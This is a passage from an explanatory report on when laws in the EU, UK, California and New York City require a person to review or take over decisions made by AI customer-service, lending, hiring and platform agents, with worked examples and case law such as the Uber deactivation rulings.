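The consequences of an inadequate review, shown in the last row, matter as much as the definitions. In the EU, an inadequate review can make the decision itself unlawful. In the UK, the company must usually tell the customer about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. In California, the business must give notice beforehand and normally let people opt out, although it can avoid the opt-out by offering an appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the decision. A company operating in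 all three places can train its reviewers to one standard, but the consequences of falling short of it may differ.

### When a customer volunteers sensitive data

The GDPR has a stricter rule for special categories of data. Article 9 covers data that reveal a person's racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also covers genetic data, data about health, sex life or sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify a person. A voiceprint that a bank uses to check who is calling belongs to the last group, but a recording of a customer's voice does not automatically belong to it.

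Companies may not process special category data without a specific ground. Under Article 22, they also may not base a solely automated decision on this data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law serving a substantial public interest allows it. In either case, the company also needs suitable safeguards. A lender that relies on the contract exception to let its agent decide on loans therefore cannot rely on it to let the agent base those decisions on an applicant's illness. The UK has kept a similar restriction for special category data, although it has relaxed the rule for other data.

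A company can avoid collecting most sensitive personal information through an online form by not asking for it, but customers volunteer it when they explain themselves to an agent. An employee who needs Thursdays off might tell the scheduling agent about her chemotherapy, or a courier might write that he missed a shift because of a union meeting. That information is then in the chat log and in the text from which the model produces its next answer. Even if no company rule mentions health, the company will find it hard to show that the diagnosis had no influence on what the model did.

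How the agent should handle the information depends on whether the request needs it. If a customer mentions his diabetes while changing a delivery address, the request doesn't need that information, so the agent should change the address without asking about the illness. The company should keep the remark out of his customer profile and delete it from the log as soon as it can. If the agent has to make a more important decision later in the same chat, the system should start that decision afresh with only the facts the written rule requires, so that the model's input doesn't include the remark.

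If the sensitive fact is the reason for the request, as with the employee's chemotherapy, deleting it would do harm because the manager would see an employee who wants Thursdays off for no stated reason. The agent should leave the decision to a person, tell her so, and ask for nothing more about her treatment. It should then put her words in a part of the handover record that only the people who decide can open. It should not refuse the request or suggest that she would do better to leave out the medical details.

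Asking for explicit consent and letting the agent carry on can work for a customer who understands what she is agreeing to and can just as easily choose a person instead. It works badly for employees, who can rarely refuse their employer freely, and for people in distress. Passing the case to a person deals with the rule on solely automated decisions, but the company still needs a ground under Article 9 for using the data. For an employer, this will often be a duty under employment law.

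The rule applies to favourable decisions too. A lender that wants its agent to grant payment breaks immediately should therefore offer them, up to some limit, to any borrower who asks, regardless of illness. The agent can then grant a break to a borrower in hospital without taking his hospital stay into account.

The planned reform of the GDPR is unlikely to help companies much. It contains an exception for sensitive data that happen to remain in AI systems, but the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May, states that the exception should not cover such data "collected through prompts", which include customers' messages to an AI agent.

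### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Its oversight rules are meant to ensure that people can keep a system under control while it is in use, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR applies to individual decisions about particular people. High-risk systems include those that select job applicants, manage workers or assess individuals' creditworthiness, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. An agent that only handles returns for a shoe shop is normally not high-risk.

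Article 14 applies mainly to the provider, the company that develops the system or puts its name on it. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. These people should be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A screen that shows only "Recommend refusal" and a green button would be hard to reconcile with these requirements, even if the full file were available several clicks away.

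Article 26 sets duties for the deployer, the company that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also monitor the system, keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people when a system of this kind makes or helps make decisions about them. A bank that builds its own credit agent is both provider and deployer, so it has both sets of duties.

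Complying with either the AI Act or the GDPR does not guarantee compliance with the other. A lender's well-trained staff could watch its credit agent all day, stop it when something looks wrong and examine a sample of its refusals. That may be good oversight under the AI Act, but each refusal nobody examined is still a solely automated decision under the GDPR. Conversely, an officer might carefully decide every case using a system so badly documented that its provider has breached Article 14 of the AI Act.

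These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment or credit, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products such as machinery. Many older pages give the earlier date of August 2026, which the AI part of a reform package called the Digital Omnibus postponed. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital legislation, records a provisional agreement between Parliament and Council on 7 May 2026 and Parliament's adoption of its position on 16 June. Final adoption followed on 29 June, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The postponement does not affect Article 22, which has applied since 2018.

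### Will Article 22 change?

The other part of the Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR, is still only a proposal. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which companies may take solely automated decisions. Under that text, a company could have relied on the contract exception even where a person could have taken the decision just as well. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, objected that the Commission was moving away from a general ban, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, also saw a shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

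The present exception requires a bank to explain why a person could not reasonably decide a claim. Under the Commission's text, the bank would only have to show that the decision itself was necessary for the contract, which is true of almost every decision about a payment or a loan.

The member states seem to have been unconvinced. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that the Council's first compromise text appeared to have dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22. But according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, a later draft included a recital restating the right not to be subject to automated processing, with exceptions.

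The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that Parliament has yet to adopt one and that the file has attracted more than 1,000 amendments. Negotiations can't begin until Parliament adopts its position, so the present Article 22 still applies. A company that designs its handovers around the Commission's text is relying on a version that the member states had already moved away from in the spring.

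### One lender, two reviewers

Suppose a lender's AI agent interviews loan applicants, collects their documents and recommends whom to refuse. At first, the company sends the recommendations to an officer who approves 300 rejections an hour. He has 15 years' experience in lending, and his contract allows him to overrule the agent. But he has only 12 seconds for each applicant, enough to read the name, the amount and the recommendation.

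Under the European guidelines, the reviewer has the competence and authority but doesn't consider the relevant data, so the refusals are solely automated. In California, he would fail the requirement to analyse the output and other relevant information, however well he knew the system. The British Act is less explicit, but since the agent's profiling produces practically the whole result, it is difficult to see how a 12-second review could be meaningful. If the lender assumed that his signature took its refusals outside Article 22, it has probably not looked for an exception or set up a review, and each of the 300 refusals he signs an hour may be unlawful in the EU.

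In the second arrangement, the same recommendations go to an officer who can reopen the file. She reads the applicant's own answers before the recommendation, knows which mistakes the agent tends to make, and can phone the applicant, ask for another payslip and grant the loan. She spends ten minutes on a typical case. This satisfies all three tests if she actually does these things. If the logs show that she has not opened a document in six months, her power to reopen files will help the lender little more than her colleague's signature did.

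Having an officer review every rejection is expensive. At ten minutes a case, 300 rejections an hour would occupy 50 officers, and few lenders will employ that many. If the lender instead lets the agent refuse applicants alone, and one in twenty contests the refusal, three officers can handle the 15 cases an hour that come back. In the EU, the lender may do this only if it qualifies for an exception, doesn't base the refusals on sensitive data, and explains each refusal well enough for the applicant to contest it. It also has to make contesting easy. If it hid the option, fewer applicants would contest, and the lender would look more efficient because it could manage with one officer.

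## How quickly must a customer be able to reach a person?

A customer with a right to a human reviewer can still spend hours trying to get past a chatbot. Requiring companies to connect customers to a person on request is meant to prevent that, but how much it helps depends largely on the wait. California has passed a law that gives large companies 15 minutes to make the connection, although they may offer an appointment instead. New York City has proposed a rule that sets no time limit but specifies in more detail how customers must be able to leave the automated system.

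### California's fifteen minutes

California's governor signed AB 1609, a bill on customer service chatbots, on 28 September 2026, and according to the National Law Review it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally, wherever they are based, and covers their telephone lines as well as their chatbots. It covers only customers who live in California, based on their account address. The law concerns goods and paid services, so a service with a free version that users can upgrade later falls at least partly outside it.

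Each of these companies must give customers a "simple customer service feature" for requesting a person, on every platform where it provides customer service. This can be a menu option or a chatbot that understands common ways of asking, such as "let me talk to someone". The law does not limit the number of steps, so a retailer's AI agent could first reply, "I can probably sort this out, what is your order number?" But the time limit runs from the customer's request, and any time the agent spends persuading her to stay counts towards it.

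After the request, the company must make a good faith effort either to connect the customer with a person within 15 minutes or to give her a specific appointment within one business day, when a person will call or otherwise connect with her. The text does not let the customer choose between these options. A retailer could answer every request with an appointment for the following day, and a customer who asks at 4 p.m. on a Friday might not speak to anyone until Monday afternoon. That wait is tolerable if her sofa is the wrong colour, but not if her hotel has no record of her booking for Saturday night. Pharmacies covered by a state rule on advising patients have a third option of returning the call within one business hour.

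The duty applies during regular business hours, meaning the hours when the company customarily offers customer service. The definition mentions ten hours a day over a five-day week, or eight hours a day over seven days. If the cardholder with the disputed €480 payment had lived in California, the law probably would not have helped her on Saturday evening.

It also limits waiting after the customer has reached somebody. The company must make a good faith effort to keep any single hold to 15 minutes and the total, including "escalation queues", to one hour. If the first employee can't settle the problem and transfers the customer to the billing team, which then transfers her to a supervisor, both waits count toward the same hour.

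The 15-minute limit does not apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail. A company does not have to open a channel that it did not offer on 1 January 2027. A company that has no telephone support on that date does not have to add it, provided customers can promptly connect with a person some other way. An online business that has a customer service number must display it clearly on its website.

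The "good faith effort" standard softens all of these limits. A company meets it by using commercially reasonable and practicable standards that it designed to achieve compliance, so a retailer with a sensible plan can miss the 15-minute limit on a bad day without breaking the law. Companies are also excused in unforeseen circumstances beyond their reasonable control, and in emergencies such as power cuts and computer outages.

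The law exempts telephone and water companies for services that already comply with the state utility regulator's rules, and hospitals for communications about care, appointments and bills. It also doesn't apply to consumer reporting agencies, the American counterparts of SCHUFA. Someone whose loan application failed because of an error in her credit file therefore can't use the law to reach a person at the agency that holds the file.

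A company that breaks the law faces a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for the first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one. If a retailer without any reasonable plan ignored 1,000 requests, and a court counted each as a violation, the maximum penalty would be just under $10 million, or about 2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest companies covered. Only public prosecutors can bring a case under the law itself, but the National Law Review points out that customers may still try to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows claims based on breaches of other laws.

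The text does not require companies to record how long customers waited, so a prosecutor who suspects that a company routinely makes customers wait an hour will have to rely on whatever records the company kept.

### How the bill went from five minutes to fifteen

The first proposal was much stricter. In January, the Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026), the bill's author, announced that the bill would require a live representative within five minutes of a request, by chat or telephone. By March, the bill also capped total hold time at ten minutes, according to Reason Foundation.

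In a letter of 9 April, a coalition of business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2026) called the requirements "vastly infeasible and onerous" and warned of massive costs. Five days later, the legislators amended the bill. The California State Assembly's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), an analysis of the amended version, describes a good faith effort to provide a person within 15 minutes. In June the legislators added the appointment as an alternative, according to successive digests of the bill.

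Lawmakers thus tripled the limit and then added an alternative of up to one business day. The final text also omits an early version's requirements to run a complaints process for customers who could not reach a person and, for certain companies, to offer telephone service. But the law became stricter in one respect, because the signed version provides a penalty for a single violation, whereas the early version penalised only a "pattern or practice" of violations.

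CalChamber still opposed the bill in June despite these changes. But the Assembly, which had first passed it by 56 votes to 16, accepted the Senate's amendments by 58 to 18 on 31 August.

### Food delivery

California already had a narrower law for food delivery platforms, AB 578, which the governor signed in October 2025. Outsource Accelerator, a trade publication, reports that companies such as Uber Eats and DoorDash can still use AI for routine enquiries, but must promptly pass a problem to a person when their automated systems fail to resolve it.

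This duty applies when the software fails, whereas AB 1609 applies when the customer asks for a person. That helps customers who don't know they can ask, but it raises the question of who decides that the software has failed, which is much harder to identify than a request. If a platform treats every abandoned chat as resolved, customers who gave up in frustration will never reach a person. AB 1609 adds to a company's duties under other laws, so a delivery platform above the revenue threshold will need to respond to both requests and failures.

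### New York City's proposed rule

On 20 October 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) proposed a rule against "doom loops", in which automated systems keep sending customers through the same menus. Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, reports that the rule would apply to any company doing business in the city and to any customer service system in which technology handles all or "substantially all" of the communication. That includes old-fashioned telephone menus. Under30CEO's *AI Customer Service Rules*, an article for small businesses, notes that the City's press release mentions no minimum business size, so a shop with five employees and a chatbot should assume the rule would cover it.

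Sources differ on whether the rule would cover banks. Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los “bucles sin salida”* (2026), citing Bloomberg Law, reports that it would not apply to companies under federal jurisdiction, including airlines and national banks. The National Law Review treats it as an open question for both national and state-chartered banks. The proposal lists fraud claims and billing disputes among the enquiries it covers, but whether the cardholder would benefit might depend on whether her bank has a national or state charter.

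The New York proposal would require a company to tell the customer promptly that she is dealing with an automated system and to give her a "single-step transfer mechanism", such as a button, voice command or menu option. According to Infobae, the company could not make her go through further automated stages or justify asking for a person. An agent that asks for an order number before transferring her would therefore be a problem under the proposal, even if she reached a person within two minutes.

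If no person is available, or the queue is unreasonably long, the company could tell the customer how to get help from one. Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) counts six permitted methods. Infobae's examples include opening hours, a telephone number, an email address, a web form and a way to leave a message with a stated response time. This is sensible for a small shop that closes at six, but an email address doesn't guarantee an answer by any particular time, and a company that employs too few people will often have nobody available. The proposal does require help in a "reasonable and timely manner", but how quickly customers got it would depend largely on how strictly the DCWP enforced those words.

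A company that offered neither the transfer nor one of the alternatives would be presumed to be engaging in a deceptive and unconscionable trade practice unless it proved otherwise. The DCWP would not have to show that anybody was deceived. It would be a separate violation to advertise customer service while "repeatedly and unreasonably" sending people to menus that don't address their questions, or giving them irrelevant or wrong answers. A company could not avoid responsibility by blaming its software.

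The record-keeping duties go well beyond those in California's law. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026), a law firm's advice to businesses, lists logs of every covered interaction, the disclosures made at the start, annual totals, and records of the alternatives the company gave customers for reaching a person. Companies would have to keep all of this for at least three years. The DCWP could use the logs to check whether a company that says it has nobody free only on busy days has the same problem on most days. The logs would also contain a lot of personal information, including whatever customers volunteer about their health or debts.

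Fines would be $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for a third or later one within two years of an earlier penalty, and the company might also have to compensate customers. Private lawsuits could eventually cost companies much more. The City Council is considering a separate bill, the POWER Act, that would let consumers and some non-profit organisations sue over unlawful business practices. As of November, the Council had not scheduled a hearing on it, according to the National Law Review's *NYC’s UNCAP Act*.

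The rule was still a proposal on 17 November, according to WilmerHale. Sundaram and the National Law Review give 19 November as the date of the public hearing, but Legal 500, writing on 30 October, gives 18 December for both the hearing and the end of the comment period. The hearing may have been postponed, but a company that wants to comment should rely on the City's notice. The proposal gives no effective date, but the head of the DCWP, Samuel Levine, has said that companies will get a transition period.

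The main differences between California's general law and the New York proposal are as follows.

| | California, AB 1609 | New York City, proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with exemptions | Businesses that serve city consumers through automated systems, apparently of any size; the position of banks is disputed |
| What starts the clock | The customer's request for a person | There is no clock, but one step must be enough to request a transfer |
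| Time allowed | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | No fixed time; help must be reasonable and timely |
| What excuses delay | A good faith effort; unforeseen circumstances, emergencies and outages | Nobody available or an unreasonably long queue, if the company explains how else to reach a person |
| Records | No duty in the law | At least three years |
| Who enforces | Public prosecutors | The DCWP |
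| Penalty | Up to $5,000, then up to $10,000 | $525, then $1,050, then $3,500, and possibly compensation |

### Are fixed time limits a good idea?

Supporters of the bill argue that companies save money by using chatbots while their customers lose time. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes labour unions describing people who lose hours of work over a simple appointment, or who can't reach a pharmacist about their medication. The Communications Workers of America, the union that sponsored the bill, has an obvious interest in keeping customer service jobs, but that doesn't make the complaint wrong. A company loses little by keeping a customer waiting for an hour unless she leaves, and switching banks or internet providers is a nuisance.

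According to Under30CEO, New York City also cited older Gartner research in which chatbots resolved 58 percent of returns or cancellations but only 17 percent of billing disputes. Those rates may well not hold for an AI agent that can look up a payment and refund it. The gap between the two will probably last longer, because a return usually follows a written rule while a billing dispute often depends on who is telling the truth. The City also cited joint research by Protect Borrowers, an advocacy group that supports the rule, and a centre at Columbia Law School, according to the group's *NYC Proposes Rule Banning AI Chatbot Abuses* (2026).

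Opponents mostly object to the cost. CalChamber (2026) argues in its June letter that the Californian bill would be expensive to comply with, would raise prices and might make service worse. Reason Foundation considered the five-minute limit too rigid. A fixed limit is hardest to meet when demand rises suddenly.

Suppose a clothes shop's staff can handle 200 conversations an hour, and 300 customers ask for a person between nine and ten one morning during the January sales, at an even rate. The queue grows by 100 people over the hour, and the last customer to join waits half an hour. The 250 customers who ask after ten past nine wait more than five minutes, and the 150 who ask after half past nine wait more than 15. Changing the limit from five minutes to 15 would therefore reduce the number of late connections from 250 to 150, which is still half the customers.

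The law as signed lets the shop offer those 150 people an appointment by Tuesday. Without that option, the shop would have to rely on having made a good faith effort, because it would struggle to argue that the January sales were unforeseen. Appointments therefore answer most of the objection about peaks, but only by letting the shop take longer than 15 minutes. The shop may also find it cheaper to offer them on quiet days.

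Customers might not mind an appointment as much as legislators assumed, but many would mind a 15-minute queue. The Senate committee quotes a 2024 Forbes column about a survey of 594 consumers, in which 81 percent said they would rather wait a minute or more for a person than deal with an AI assistant immediately. Only 28 percent of that group, or less than a quarter of everyone surveyed, said they would wait more than five minutes. The survey came from the columnist's own company, and people are poor judges of how long they would wait. Still, it suggests many would give up before California's limit expired.

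InternetWorks, an association of internet companies, objected to the Californian bill for a different reason, arguing that time limits push employees to prioritise speed over solving the problem. This seems right, if incomplete. An employee with 30 people waiting behind the current caller has a reason to end the conversation, and the bill regulates how soon the conversation starts and how long the customer is on hold, but not whether her problem is solved. InternetWorks' other objections are weaker. It complained that a free app would face the same rules as a paid subscription, but the June version already excluded services with a free option. It also complained that companies would have to provide telephone support, but that version let a company without a telephone line use other methods.

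New York's proposal avoids the pressure of a time limit by judging the quality of the help instead. Infobae quotes Steven Fulop, who heads the business group Partnership for New York City, asking how anyone would decide whether a chatbot had solved a problem. The proposal doesn't quite require a solution, since a company would break the rule only by being unhelpful "repeatedly and unreasonably". But inspectors could more easily disagree about whether three useless answers in a row are unreasonable than about whether 15 minutes had passed.

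### Representatives without authority

Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown University, doubts that access to a person will help much. According to the National Law Review's summary of his objection to the New York proposal, representatives may be unable to resolve anything because they must follow a script or lack authority, and the cost of compliance may raise prices for everybody. The concern about authority also applies to California, where the person who answers needs no authority to change a decision.

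Supporters of the New York proposal reply that a company should answer for the consequences of its technology, no matter who answers the phone. That is a good argument for the ban on irrelevant and wrong answers, but it doesn't show that the transfer itself will help. A better reply is that even an employee with little authority can do things the automated system may have failed to do, such as noticing that a customer whose case was filed as a late delivery is describing fraud, and sending the case to the right team. How often this happens is unclear, and Levitin is surely right about companies where the employee has the same information as the chatbot and repeats its refusal.

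A legislature could meet the objection by requiring the first person a customer reaches either to have the authority to settle the problem or to say who will settle it and by when. California's one-hour limit on holds and escalation queues comes closest. It discourages companies from transferring customers repeatedly, but it sets no deadline for a decision. A company can go further without a law. If the cardholder asks for a person and an employee answers in four minutes, he should be able to reopen her claim or send it to the disputes officer, and tell her what day the officer will decide.

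## What must a person decide in hiring, discipline and dismissal?

As with the cardholder's refund, the employment decisions that most need a person are the unfavourable ones, such as rejecting an applicant, disciplining or dismissing a worker, closing a platform account, or refusing a disability accommodation. An accommodation is a change to the job or the selection process that lets a disabled person take part. An AI agent can do much of the preparatory work. How far the law reserves these decisions for a person depends on the country and, in the United States, also on whether they affect an applicant or an employee.

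### Four kinds of agent

Applicants and workers mostly meet four kinds of agent. A screening chatbot asks about qualifications and availability, and a voice interviewer conducts job interviews. An HR help agent answers employees' questions about leave, pay and conduct. A platform support agent handles drivers' and couriers' problems with orders, payments and accounts.

| Agent | What it may do alone | What a person decides |
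|---|---|---|
| Screening chatbot | Explain the job, collect answers, book interviews | Whether to reject the applicant |
| Voice interviewer | Ask the questions and record the answers | What the answers are worth, and whom to hire or reject |
| HR help agent | Explain a policy, book leave that the written rules allow | Discipline, dismissal, and any refusal of an accommodation |
| Platform support agent | Explain a payment, collect evidence about a complaint | Whether to restrict, suspend or close the account |

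An agent can easily stray from the second column into the third. If an HR agent tells an employee how to appeal against a written warning and adds that appeals seldom succeed, it discourages her from appealing, as the bank's remark about confirmed payments would discourage the cardholder.

Fixed requirements are a harder case because a written rule decides the outcome, but the applicant's answer may still need a recruiter's judgement. Suppose a job requires a driving licence, and an applicant answers no when a screening chatbot asks whether he has one. He could mean that he takes his test on Thursday or that his licence is from another country. The chatbot can tell him about the requirement, ask whether there is anything the employer should know, and leave a recruiter to close the application. If the recruiter then closes 500 of these applications with one click, her involvement will count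 for no more than that of the lending officer who had 12 seconds for each applicant.

### An experiment with 70,000 applications

The best evidence that an employer can let AI interview applicants while people decide whom to hire comes from Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), a field experiment with a recruitment firm filling customer service jobs in the Philippines. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in recruitment, the firm received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. The researchers randomly assigned eligible applicants to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two. In every group, human recruiters evaluated the interviews and used them, along with a standardised test, to decide whom to hire.

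The main comparison covers the 53,660 applications that went directly to a human or an AI interviewer. In the August 2025 version, about 9.7 percent of applicants in the AI group received an offer, against 8.7 percent in the human group, a relative increase of 12 percent. Job starts were 18 percent higher in the AI group, and the share of applicants who were hired and still employed after 30 days was 17 percent higher. Among applicants who could choose, 78 percent chose the AI. In the transcripts, the AI interviews drew out more information relevant to hiring, which may be one reason for the better results. The recruiters scored those interviews higher but gave more weight to the test when deciding, perhaps because they trusted the interviews less.

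For high-volume, entry-level jobs, the experiment is strong evidence that recruiters can decide well about applicants they haven't interviewed themselves. It provides very little evidence about automatic rejection, because people made the decisions in every group. More than nine in ten applicants in both groups received no offer, and the results don't show how many of them would have done the job well. The 30-day retention figures cover only the people whom recruiters chose.

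An employer could also reject some applicants by accident. In the experiment, about 5 percent of applicants broke off the AI interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and technical problems affected about 7 percent. Out of 1,000 applicants, as many as 120 could have an incomplete interview for reasons unrelated to their ability. If the employer's system treats an unfinished interview as a withdrawal, software has rejected them. A better default is to keep the application open and offer an interview with a person.

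### When a ranking rejects people

Suppose 2,000 people apply for a job, software ranks them, and the recruiter reads only the first 50 applications. She considers those 50 with some care, but the ranking has in effect rejected the other 1,950, although nobody at the company would describe it that way. After the SCHUFA judgment, an employer in the EU would struggle to argue that such a ranking merely prepares for a person's decision. Reading a random sample from further down the list would help her find out whether the software makes mistakes, but a person still wouldn't be deciding each rejection.

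*Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a federal court in California, concerns software of this type. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday denies that its software discriminates and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

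In July 2024, the judge allowed Mobley to sue Workday as an "agent" of those employers, which in law means someone to whom they had delegated part of their job. She reasoned that the software, as he described it, took part in hiring decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. In May 2025, she let the age discrimination claim proceed provisionally as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decides whether the software discriminated, and the court can still break up the collective once it has seen the evidence. But a supplier whose agent screens applicants can no longer assume that only the employer will be sued.

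American law mostly regulates the results of automated hiring and what applicants are told about it, and seldom requires a person to make the decision. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on applicants or workers, and has required them to disclose that they use it. New York City requires notice to candidates and an independent bias audit of certain hiring tools within the year before their use. An employer could comply with both laws and still let software make every rejection. Colorado's 2024 act went further by providing an appeal with human review where technically feasible, but legislators postponed its start to June 2026 while they debated changes. Employers there should check the current text before relying on a summary of the original.

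### Requests for an accommodation

American disability law requires employers to provide reasonable accommodations to applicants and employees unless this would cause undue hardship, and EU law contains a similar duty. Under the American regulator's guidance, people don't have to cite the law or use the word "accommodation" when they ask for one. An applicant is probably asking for one when she tells a voice interviewer that she stammers and asks whether she can answer in writing. An employee probably is too when he asks the HR agent whether there is "some rule about chairs" because he hasn't been able to stand for a whole shift since his operation. An agent that looks for the word "accommodation" will therefore miss many requests.

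The HR agent's most likely mistake is to treat a request for an adjustment as a question about policy. When an employee says a health problem makes it hard to stand, the agent replies that shop-floor staff must stand and marks the conversation as resolved. The agent has in effect refused the request, and the employer would find it hard to argue later that the employee never asked. The agent should therefore hand over whenever someone mentions a health problem together with a difficulty at work. Some of these handovers will be unnecessary, but a two-minute call from HR costs far less than having an employee give up and leave.

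A person has to take these cases because the employer and employee usually have to work out the answer by talking. The employer may not be able to offer a seat at the till but could move the employee to the stockroom, and the employee knows best whether that would help. The American rules call this exchange an "interactive process". While the employee waits for an answer, the company should not discipline him for sitting down.

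The agent can still grant many requests itself. If the employer lets every applicant choose between a spoken interview, written questions and a human interviewer, an applicant who stammers can pick one without mentioning her stammer, which is better for her than a quick handover. If she needs something else, the agent should stop the interview without scoring it and pass her request, in her own words, to a person.

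### What Uber said its staff did

Courts have looked most closely at what staff actually do in cases where platforms used software to close workers' accounts, because platforms have done this for longer than employers have used AI agents. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided several cases brought by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated some of the drivers for alleged fraud. It said that its software only flagged suspicious behaviour, and that employees in a specialised risk team investigated each case and had to agree before deactivating anybody. A lower court had accepted this explanation in 2021.

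On the evidence before it, the Court of Appeal considered the human part in Uber's decisions to be little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what its employees did in these cases, what qualifications they had or how much they knew, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts. The Ola case concerned information rather than dismissal. Ola used software to score drivers for likely fraud and to make deductions from their pay, and the court held that the drivers were entitled to know more about how it worked.

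Uber lost the case largely because it lacked proof. Two employees may have examined every file carefully, but a company that can describe only its procedure will have difficulty showing that in court. A platform therefore needs to record, for each case, what the employee read, whom she called and why she decided as she did.

The Dutch data protection authority later fined Uber €824,990,000 for similar conduct between 2018 and 2022. According to Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* (2026), a law firm's summary, 171 drivers in France had complained. The authority found that Uber's software had deactivated accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings without meaningful human involvement, but said that Uber had since changed its practices. Uber has appealed. In Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*,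 Uber says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivation. It also argues that few drivers were affected, since it deactivated 126 in Europe over low ratings in 2021.

The case covers more than those 126, because the authority also objected to temporary suspensions. Even if a company reverses a suspension after two days, a driver who rents his car by the week still has to pay for those days.

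### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive settles much of the argument over whether a suspension is serious enough to require a human decision. Under Article 10(5), a human being must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate the account or contract of a person who works through a platform, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. Human approval must come before the decision takes effect. The rule covers self-employed people as well as employees and, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, has no exception for contracts or consent.

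A delivery platform can't let its agent suspend a courier, even for an hour while somebody looks into a complaint, although a bank may let its agent block a card. If a customer reports at two in the morning that a courier threatened her, the platform needs somebody on duty who can suspend him. The agent may take her statement, save the messages and alert that person.

The directive does not define a decision "taken by a human being", so a platform might argue that an employee who clicks "confirm" has taken it. The rulings on Uber suggest this argument is risky. The directive also requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee the effects of automated decisions. These people must have the competence, training and authority to override the decisions. The directive protects them from discipline and dismissal for doing this job, which is sensible because employees are likely to stop overriding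 decisions if they expect their manager to complain each time.

Article 11 adds duties to explain and review. Suppose a platform suspends a courier because his phone showed that he didn't move for 40 minutes during a delivery. If an automated system took or supported the decision, the platform must give him written reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect. It must also name a contact person who can discuss the facts with him and has the competence, training and authority for the role. An AI support agent can deliver the written reasons, but it can't be the contact person.

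If the courier requests a review, perhaps because his bicycle had broken down, the platform must send him a reasoned written reply within two weeks of receiving the request. At €80 a day and six days a week, he could lose €960 while he waits. If the decision infringed his rights, the platform must also correct it within two weeks of the original decision, or pay compensation if it can't. So if he objects on the fifth day, the platform has until the nineteenth to reply but only until the fourteenth to correct a wrongful suspension.

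Article 11 doesn't cover people who count as "business users" under a separate EU regulation on online platforms, so some self-employed drivers may have to use that regulation's complaints procedure. The rule that a human must decide still applies to them.

The directive also restricts how an agent may detect that a courier needs a person. Platforms may not process personal data about a worker's emotional or psychological state with automated monitoring or decision-making systems, or with other automated systems that take or support decisions affecting the worker in any way. A shop's agent can escalate when a customer sounds desperate, but a platform that scores couriers' messages for anger or distress risks breaking the law. Relying on the subject of the message, such as an accident, an unpaid order or a suspended account, and on any request for a person is safer. From January 2027, California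 employers also may not use AI surveillance tools to infer a person's emotional state, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026), though a help agent might not count as such a tool.

### Most countries missed the deadline

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to 444.hu's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian article based on reporting by EUobserver. Roughly ten others had finished consultations or published plans by then. In late November, eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026).

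The European Commission can now start proceedings against the countries that are late. These take time, beginning with a formal letter and ending, if necessary, with fines from the Court of Justice. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) quotes Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute, who didn't find the delay especially dramatic, particularly in countries with recent or coming elections. She was more worried that some governments might use the new laws to weaken existing protections.

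The delay matters to individual couriers because a directive is addressed to states, so a courier generally can't enforce it against a private company until his country has passed a law. If software suspends a courier in Germany now, he will have to rely mainly on the GDPR and argue about whether the effect was significant and the human involvement meaningful, while a courier in Italy can cite the new rule. A platform that works in both countries would be wise to build its handovers to the directive's standard now, since Germany will have to adopt it anyway and the Uber fine shows that breaching the GDPR can already be expensive.

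### California's law on discipline and dismissal

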